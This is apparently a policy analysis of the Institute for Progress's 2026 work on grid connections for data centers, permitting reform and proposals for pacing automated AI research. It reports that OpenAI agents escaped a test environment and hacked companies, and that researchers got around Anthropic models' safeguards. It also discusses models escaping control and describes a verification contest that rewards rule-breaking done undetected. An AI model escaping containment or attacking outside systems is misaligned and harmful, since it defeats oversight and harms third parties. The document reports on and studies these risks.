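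FERC announced that its orders to grid operators address five subjects: faster studies, fair and open division of transmission costs, data centers built beside power plants, services for flexible users, and joint studies of data centers and the plants that supply them. The aim was to handle requests within 90 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Acts to Speed Up Power Grid Hook-Ups for AI Data Centers* (2026). In its order to PJM, the largest of the operators, FERC (2026) suggested that the rules cover new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts.

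Cybersecurity is not among the five subjects. FERC took up the faster connections that IFP supported but not the security conditions, much as the administration had done with permits in July 2025. The match on flexible users also doesn't show that IFP had influence, because the Energy Department's principles already included that idea.

NERC came closer to IFP's position. IFP had asked for a new category of regulated company for data center operators, and in April 2026 NERC proposed one, called "computational load entities". But NERC's own task force on large users, set up in 2024, also recommended such a category, so the proposal isn't evidence that IFP influenced NERC. The first standards NERC planned for the new category left out cybersecurity.

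FERC's orders have been slow to produce results. RMI, an energy research group, notes that they apply only to the six regional operators. On October 9 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that lacked matching new generation, finding that it intruded on state powers and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). IFP's fast lane would be voluntary, which might make it easier to defend, but the ruling shows that FERC is cautious about its authority over retail customers.

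In November PJM proposed studying new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That would be much shorter than seven years, but still four times FERC's 90-day goal. Other parties have until December 15 to respond to the operators' filings. One commissioner has said that FERC will dictate solutions if the operators don't find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

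### The SPEED and FREEDOM Acts

FERC can't shorten the environmental reviews that other federal agencies must complete before they approve a power line or pipeline. Opponents can also sue under NEPA, claiming that an agency's review missed something. If a judge agrees, the agency may have to redo part of the review while the project waits. Litigation delays projects by nearly four years on average, according to the Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*. The threat of a lawsuit also gives agencies a reason to write longer reviews, which can delay even projects that nobody challenges.

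Both parties wanted changes but had trouble agreeing on them. Breakthrough Journal's *The Fall of Permitting Reform* points out that four congressional committees share responsibility for permitting, so no chair can deliver a deal alone. Gibbs (2026) recalls in *A Bipartisan Darling* that a 2024 bill passed its Senate committee 15 to 4 but never reached a floor vote.

In December 2025 the House voted 221 to 196 for the SPEED Act, which would have narrowed NEPA reviews and limited lawsuits over them. Reason (2025) reported that, to win over some Republicans, Representative Bruce Westerman had added language giving the president more freedom to cancel recently approved projects. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group, then withdrew its support. The bill stalled in the Senate, where leading Democrats wanted to stop President Trump from blocking offshore wind farms that already had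 permits.

The FREEDOM Act, a bipartisan House bill from early 2026, would have let agencies halt a fully permitted project only to prevent clear and immediate harm, and only if they had no other option. A federal fund would have compensated developers whose permits the government revoked. Thomas Hochman of the Foundation for American Innovation told Heatmap, an energy news site, that the bill offered the protection Senate Democrats wanted. The bill's supporters hoped to merge it with parts of the SPEED Act, and that autumn Congress took up a broader compromise.

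### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

On October 12, 2026, IFP published an explanation of the compromise and called it "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet". *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House* (Henderson, 2026) says the bill would speed up federal permits for many kinds of energy and mining projects, from transmission lines to oil wells. The benefit to AI companies would be largely indirect, because the lines and pipelines that supply a data center need federal review more often than the data center itself.

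The bill also restricts the government's power to stop projects that already have permits. But its exceptions, for national security and for threats to "public health, interest, or safety", look much broader than those in the FREEDOM Act. Opponents of a Rhode Island wind farm have argued that its turbines interfered with the rescue of a fishing boat's crew, and a future administration could use a similar claim to shut a wind farm down.

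A third part of the bill would keep the cost of powering data centers off household electricity bills. In the week of the Senate vote, senators proposed exempting facilities that provide "Internet access" or "information services". For about 48 hours, many people in Washington feared that the exemption would weaken the protection, but Heatmap later called it a loophole "that wasn't".

The Senate passed the permitting bill on November 19 by 62 to 33, with 14 Democrats in favor. Tribes objected that it removed requirements to consult them, according to Huntington's *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (2026). Businesses welcomed it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Vote on Permitting Bill Marks Turning Point for American Energy* (2026) urged the House to pass it. The House did so on December 1 and sent the bill to Trump, according to the White House's *Most Significant Bipartisan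 Victory in Decades* (2026).

IFP clearly helped publicize the FREEDOM Act, but there is no good evidence that it helped write it. There is better evidence that the Foundation for American Innovation influenced the bill, because its staff had talked with the drafters. Zachary Graves of the foundation sits on IFP's board, but that doesn't show that IFP contributed to the text.

### State restrictions and moratoria

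Faster federal approvals do not remove state and local objections. Heatmap's *How Virginia, Texas, and Other States Are Starting to Regulate Data Centers* reports that polls show Americans dislike data centers, especially those for AI. In spring 2026 some smaller states, including Maine, were considering a complete moratorium, but the five states with the most disputes were more cautious.

| State | Position in spring 2026 |
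|---|---|
| Virginia | Legislature passed a bill on noise and distance from homes and schools, and another on disclosing water use; lawmakers disagreed over a large tax break |
| Pennsylvania | House Democrats backed a bill to make data centers pay for grid upgrades and use less power at peak times; it was waiting in the state Senate |
| Texas | New connection standards were about to apply to sites of 75 megawatts or more |
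| Georgia | Legislature went home without ending a tax break |
| Indiana | Leaders were split between faster permits and ending a tax break |

A data center moratorium in one small state would do little harm to the American lead in AI, because companies could build elsewhere. Similar bans in Virginia and Texas would matter much more, and FERC could not overrule them, because it has no authority over where companies put data centers. IFP warned in June that rising electricity prices could increase opposition to data centers and limit construction.

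### Electricity bills and pollution

IFP argues that data centers can lower electricity prices by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. For example, if a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center then buys another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, the average price falls to 8 cents. If new equipment costs $250 million a year, the price stays at 10 cents, and at $500 million it rises to 12 cents. In the last case, households are protected only if the data center pays the extra cost itself. IFP accepts this condition, so it wants large users to pay for their grid upgrades.

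The evidence so far is less favorable than the theory. IFP itself cites a March 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which found that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices in the areas where they cluster, because the grid had to draw on older, more expensive plants. Paying for a substation does not reduce that effect. A data center would help more by bringing its own generating capacity or cutting its use at peak times. Camus estimated that each gigawatt of data center demand adds $764 million in supply costs with an ordinary connection, but that flexible sites with their own capacity could cover nearly all of the costs they add.

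Households could also end up paying for equipment that nobody uses. The AI Now Institute's *Mobilize Authority Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* warns that utilities may build too much because of poorly checked forecasts, and proposes a national database of planned data centers. The deposits IFP supports would discourage speculative requests, but they would not cover the cost of a power line if a developer later canceled. Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM didn't settle who pays for upgrades to the wider network. IFP's claim that data centers can lower bills is sound in principle, but it depends on rules that FERC and the states have not finished writing.

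The evidence on local pollution is more limited and varies by site. In Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, residents alleged that construction of one large data center caused cloudy water. Air pollution depends mainly on the source of power. A site with its own gas plant may burn fuel all year, whereas a flexible site on the grid would need backup power for only 40 to 70 hours. IFP's fast lane could therefore reduce pollution near data centers, especially if they used batteries, but more of the pollution would come from the power plants that supply the grid. Diesel generators would still expose neighbors to fumes on the hottest and coldest days.

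## Automated AI research and the two policy camps, July to December 2026

Most of IFP's work on chips, visas and electricity is meant to help the United States build AI faster than China. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow the use of AI to build better AI. IFP replied nine days later that the government should prepare for a slowdown, but it did not say that one was needed.

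### The pacing letter

An AI model that speeds up AI research could help produce a better model, which would speed up research further. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The people who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" feared that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They also thought that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The full text is in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

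OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had helped write the AI Action Plan while working in President Trump's White House. According to a count Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The total number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The letter therefore shows that many senior people were worried, but not that most employees agreed.

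A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### IFP's verdict on the letter's three claims

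On August 6, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divided the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. The paper noted that the letter did not specifically justify any of them.

IFP found the most support for the claim about automation. It divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. Altman wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. If that pace continues, models would by then handle tasks about six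 and a half times as long as in August 2026.

The evidence on research taste is thinner. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. This result covers only one problem and two people, and it comes from the company that makes the models. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates over 99% of research tasks by 2032, about four years later than the companies expect.

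It was less clear whether partial automation was already speeding up AI progress in general. In August, Anthropic's tests showed faster progress with its newest models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent change. IFP added that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress, for example if compute ran short.

The claim about serious risks rests more on reasoning than on data. Automating AI research could bring dangers sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and could reduce human oversight. The Institute for Progress considers three dangers plausible if progress speeds up sharply. AI could help people make biological weapons faster than others could develop defenses. Models could escape their developers' control. One company could keep a much stronger model for itself and gain too much power. The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that companies can lose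 control of their models, but the agents involved were taking a cybersecurity test, so it is weaker evidence of what automated research would add to that risk.

IFP was least sure about pacing. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They wanted to prepare for it anyway, partly because if automated research caused serious harm and the government had no plan, officials might resort to something cruder, such as a ban on new data centers.

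### What the autumn findings added

In November, METR published the most detailed outside study of a single company, after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance.

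This finding supports the letter's claim about automation, but it depends on how METR analyzed the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The finding also has a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason step by step, and the blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic got the same boost a year later. On that view, Epoch AI's index of the best models from any company shows one acceleration, in 2024, and none since.

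OpenAI then released figures on loss in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss falls as the predictions improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of human research at once.

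Epoch AI's index did not show the same break. METR hypothesized on December 5 that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers, which could explain the gap (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, METR researchers had warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

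These findings make the first claim stronger than it was in August. At least two leading companies have sped up, but it is still uncertain how much of the speedup is due to AI doing the research.

### IFP's version of pacing

IFP proposes pacing in two steps. First, experts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute out of that research. The company could use them instead to expand the use of existing AI, such as by serving more customers and building new applications, or to do research that makes AI safer and society better able to cope with it.

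IFP gave several examples of thresholds but did not endorse any. One was a model finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. Another was a set rate of improvement from one model to the next. IFP hoped that concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about the future to compromise, because someone who expects no dangerous speedup loses little by agreeing to act if one occurs.

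Pachocki has proposed another kind of threshold. Companies would agree on limits to loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore stay under a loss limit while its models became much better at research.

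### A test with Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of the kind IFP describes. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold if its overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below that threshold, but most of its confidence interval is above it. Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how one counts AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of the speedup, AI alone raised the rate from 1 to about 1.7, which is below the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible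 that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. People can therefore still be arguing about whether a company has crossed a threshold based on speed when they need to act. The encryption threshold would be easier to judge, but the danger would already be serious by the time it was crossed.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might move its compute if everyone agreed that Anthropic had crossed the line. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which focuses on catastrophic risk from AI.

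| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the compute moved out of capabilities research goes to customers and the rest to safety, which fits IFP's two goals well. The company would have 2.7 times as much compute for paying customers, so it could recover some of the cost if demand were high enough.

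The slowdown would be temporary. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the most dangerous phase by a year. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Cutting the share of compute used for research from 64% to 15% divides research compute by 4.3. If the company's total compute triples each year, as American compute has tended to, research compute returns to its old level after 16 months. IFP also says training may be becoming at least ten times more efficient each year. If that continued, the company would recover in five months, though it would probably find improvements more slowly with less research.

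IFP doesn't say what would persuade a company to give up the research it values most, which is the hardest part of its plan. Revenue from customers might not be enough if a rival continued its own research. Under the plan, crossing a threshold would only lead the government and companies to consider moving resources. This caution suits IFP's uncertainty about the risks, but it doesn't solve the competition problem in the employees' letter.

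### Five criteria and 23 recommendations

IFP wanted policies that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Each one should:

- target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
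- avoid creating a new regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

The 23 recommendations fall into seven groups.

| Group | Number | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Voluntary sharing of research data; a law on risk management and incidents |
| Government capacity | 3 | More money and access for CAISI; clearer roles for agencies; more intelligence on Chinese AI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines for very rapid progress |
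| Verification | 6 | A consortium, test hardware, prizes, a model data center, research programs and monitoring by intelligence agencies |
| Resilience | 2 | Better defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighter chip and tool controls, protection of models, more electricity and data centers |
| International cooperation | 2 | Talks with China; joint work by national AI institutes |

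Only the CAISI guidelines deal directly with when and how to pace AI development. The largest group of proposals would extend the American lead over China, mostly through measures IFP already supported. IFP argues that a longer lead would give American companies time to be careful. But the plan does not require companies to spend that time on safety, and a longer lead would clearly benefit the United States even if no one used it to slow down.

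IFP's proposal for industrial zones improves on its earlier work. In 2025 IFP wanted data centers on federal land, partly because local governments have little control there. It now proposes industrial zones only where communities opt in, with legally binding benefits such as tax revenue or school funding. Fourteen states were considering moratoria on data centers by the time of the new proposal, so local consent had become a practical need as well as a matter of fairness.

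The resilience proposals also build on earlier ones, including the projects for rewriting and patching insecure software. In August, IFP estimated that Chinese organizations would have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, leaving about four months to strengthen American defenses. For biology, IFP wants companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and it proposes $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens.

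### Transparency and the $84 million budget

IFP wants companies to disclose technical data voluntarily, such as how much research they hand over to AI and how much better their internal models are than their public ones. It would have the law cover risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

Bills in Congress already covered most of this. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover unreleased models that can speed up AI research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in May 2025. IFP found that only the duty to publish documents on model behavior needed new legislation.

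METR's visit to Anthropic makes the voluntary part look weak. IFP thought commercial objections to sharing technical data were manageable, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it didn't want confidential information to speed up other developers. If a company that signed the pacing letter withholds this much from the public, others are unlikely to volunteer more. A confidential report to the government would avoid that problem, and IFP accepts such reports for especially sensitive information.

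The government would need people who can understand those reports. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing body, and had earlier proposed a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, including computing and outside contracts. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, recommended $50 million to $100 million, so the budget has support on the right as well. IFP considers CAISI's access more important than its size. It wants the director to have direct access to a senior official and CAISI staff to work inside AI companies.

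### The verification consortium

An agreement to pace research would fail if a company or country could cheat without anyone noticing. Existing methods of catching cheats, such as large-scale inspections, are intrusive and could expose trade secrets. IFP wants technology that shows how a data center uses its chips without revealing the work itself. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on such technology.

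IFP describes four methods. Meters could record a data center's power use, because training usually causes large, coordinated peaks and serving customers does not. Better security hardware on the chips could report what they are running. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, answer a single question about them and then erase its memory. An automated system could rerun a small random sample of jobs and compare the results with what the company declared.

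The random check can work with a small sample. If a company hides 300 forbidden training jobs among its declared work and the system reruns 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing every forbidden job is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the company hides only one job, the chance of missing it is 99%, so this method works best against large, sustained violations. It can't detect jobs run in a secret data center, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared chips.

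The AI Verification Consortium would bring together CAISI, AI companies and philanthropists to decide what they need to verify, to pay for research and to set up test hardware. A single server rack can cost over $3 million, too much for most small research teams. The consortium would also hold a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of chips and agrees to mock rules, such as a ban on training new models. Teams could win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The final goal would be a complete data center whose work outsiders can verify.

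The contest is well designed because it rewards people for finding weaknesses before an agreement depends on the technology. IFP admits that contestants could not match a major government's spies. It also expects that some rules may be impossible to verify, such as one that allows a type of training only if its purpose is to make AI safer. The consortium would therefore be most useful for simple limits on compute, like the cap that Larsen and Dean propose, and less useful for IFP's more selective version of pacing.

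### Talks with China

IFP recommends that the United States use its September 2026 dialogue with China on AI risk to begin writing common guidelines. The two governments could also discuss which verification technologies they would accept. IFP cites two precedents: American and Chinese companies signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear weapons during the Cold War without trusting each other.

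At the same time, IFP wants to increase the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking tools would provide part of that increase. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, might add another seven months. IFP thinks a longer lead would strengthen the American position in talks. It could also make China less willing to accept limits, since an agreement to slow down would then keep China behind.

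Others disagree about whether the United States has to wait for China. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank, argues that pacing requires Chinese restraint in return. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the United States can pace and still stay ahead because its main advantage is its lead in compute, which it would keep. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, another proposal from the AI Futures Project, add that American rules would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. This argument is persuasive while China depends on American models, but it would weaken as Chinese companies improved.

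### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In its last criterion, IFP warns against new powers that officials might misuse. Two months earlier, the government had used an existing power to restrict two of the country's most capable models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by turning the models off for everyone, and did so. It restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30.

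*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how quickly this happened. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. The order followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk in March, after it sought limits on how the government could use its models. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on whether the June order was retaliation, as some people would call it.

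The legal basis was also uncertain. The government relied on export law, including the deemed exports rule, which extends to foreigners inside the country. But a person who types a question to a model on an American server never receives the model's software. One of Anthropic's customers sued on June 23.

IFP's criterion would not have prevented this, because it applies only to new regulatory systems. IFP's main comment on the episode is that stronger defenses against cyberattacks would have made the restrictions on Mythos unnecessary. Such defenses would reduce the danger from these models but would not change how officials decide to shut one down. IFP's plan might even strengthen the Commerce Department, which issued the order, by making it the lead agency on frontier AI and letting CAISI advise on export controls for AI products. Better expertise might improve the department's decisions,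 but it would not limit the secretary's discretion.

Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, with defined emergency powers and safeguards against political and industry influence. IFP reasonably fears that companies or officials could capture such an agency, but a law that required evidence, set a time limit and allowed an appeal would be harder to misuse than the power the government used in June.

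### Where IFP stands between the camps

The safety-first camp prioritizes preventing catastrophes, even if AI develops more slowly. The other camp, which includes think tanks, companies and many Trump administration officials, wants fewer rules for AI. Views vary within both camps. At the American Enterprise Institute, for example, Pethokoukis (2026, *FP! Week In Review #43*) favors continued AI progress, while another author accepts pacing AI development if China does the same.

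| Issue | Safety-first camp | IFP | Deregulatory camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | Larsen and Dean want audited figures on how companies use compute | Legal duties on risk and incidents; technical data voluntary | June 2026 White House order relies on voluntary cooperation |
| Licensing | Mowshowitz would make companies stop training if they fail required tests | Guidelines from CAISI, with no licensing of models | The same order disclaims any power to license models |
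| State AI laws | CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored California's SB 1047 | August report takes no position on overriding them | AI Action Plan would withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules |
| Export controls | CAIS Action Fund supports tracking exported chips | Stricter controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Nvidia opposed putting American buyers first |
| Open models | Anthropic, a company close to this camp, warns of misuse but says it never sought a ban | Supports them unless they would especially help attackers | Nvidia led an industry letter in support |
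| Data centers | Larsen and Dean would limit how companies use them | Faster construction, with security and local benefits | National Taxpayers Union accepts some public investment but warns against state direction |
| Immigration | Not part of Larsen and Dean's plan | More skilled workers, selected partly by pay | Split: the administration proposed a fee on foreign graduates' work, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it |
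| Pacing | Larsen and Dean propose a 15% cap on capabilities research | Prepare now and decide later | Pethokoukis favors continued progress |

IFP is closest to the safety-first camp on chips and closest to the deregulatory camp on licensing and construction. It differs from both on immigration, where it has its own detailed program. It takes a middle position on transparency and pacing, and accepts some legal duties and preparation but no immediate limit.

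State laws are the largest gap in its position. Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. Supporters of preemption say companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules, while opponents reply that Congress has passed no strong national rules to replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

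IFP's August report discusses two of these laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, without saying whether Congress should override them. It notes that both require companies to publish safety frameworks, but that neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The federal transparency law that IFP proposes could either add to the state laws or replace them. If it replaced them with weaker requirements, the public could get less information than before.

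### Responses from the two camps

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the report in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments, and said IFP's ideas would help supply what was missing. His support was not surprising, because Anthropic had endorsed the pacing letter and would gain from rules that also bound its competitors.

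Others in the safety-first camp want much more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which seeks an international halt, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger that AI could destroy civilization. That criticism applies even more to IFP, which was not sure that pacing was worthwhile. The AI Futures Project believes even a one-year delay would probably not be enough and should be used to prepare stronger measures. After METR's November findings, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If so, much of IFP's preparation would come too late, because the consortium would first have to turn early research into working products.

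IFP replies to this camp that no government can yet enforce a selective limit. It wrote that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing it". This is a good argument for starting the technical work but a weaker one against a simple cap, because companies could begin to audit a cap with their own records of chip use.

On the other side, Pethokoukis doubted that the government would do much to slow AI, partly because of political polarization, competition with China and the administration's inability to manage such a large effort. According to Mowshowitz, some critics saw even preparing for an agreement as a step toward international tyranny. IFP's fifth criterion addresses part of that fear, and its third means that most of the recommendations would be useful even if Pethokoukis is right.

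IFP also told this camp that paced research could still improve AI much faster than today, as long as a jump like Mythos did not happen every day. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that what opponents consider fast progress is slower than what automated research might bring. Both arguments work only on people who believe such a speedup is possible, because anyone else will see the drawbacks of new rules without the benefit.

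In November, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice, so opponents attacked ideas that supporters didn't hold and supporters promised benefits they couldn't deliver. IFP had called the term vague in August and offered a definition, but this didn't settle the matter because IFP hadn't chosen thresholds or specified incentives.

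### What reached later bills and rules

By early December 2026, the recommendations on chips and construction had made the most progress. The Chip Security Act was likely to be included in the defense bill, BIS's November rule had narrowed one of the four gaps in chip controls that IFP listed in August, and the permitting bill Congress had passed would give approved projects some of the protection IFP wanted.

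None of this agreement with the August report is good evidence that the report influenced policy. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act and the three transparency bills before IFP published it, and concern about Chinese companies renting chips was already common.

The proposals more distinctive to the report are easier to trace to it but have made less progress. None of the chip bill, the November rule or the permitting bill would create the verification consortium, give CAISI $84 million or set thresholds for automated research. The measures that moved forward all had supporters who wanted them for other reasons, such as competition with China or cheaper energy. That fits IFP's strategy of choosing policies with several benefits, but the parts of the plan needed specifically for pacing lack such supporters.
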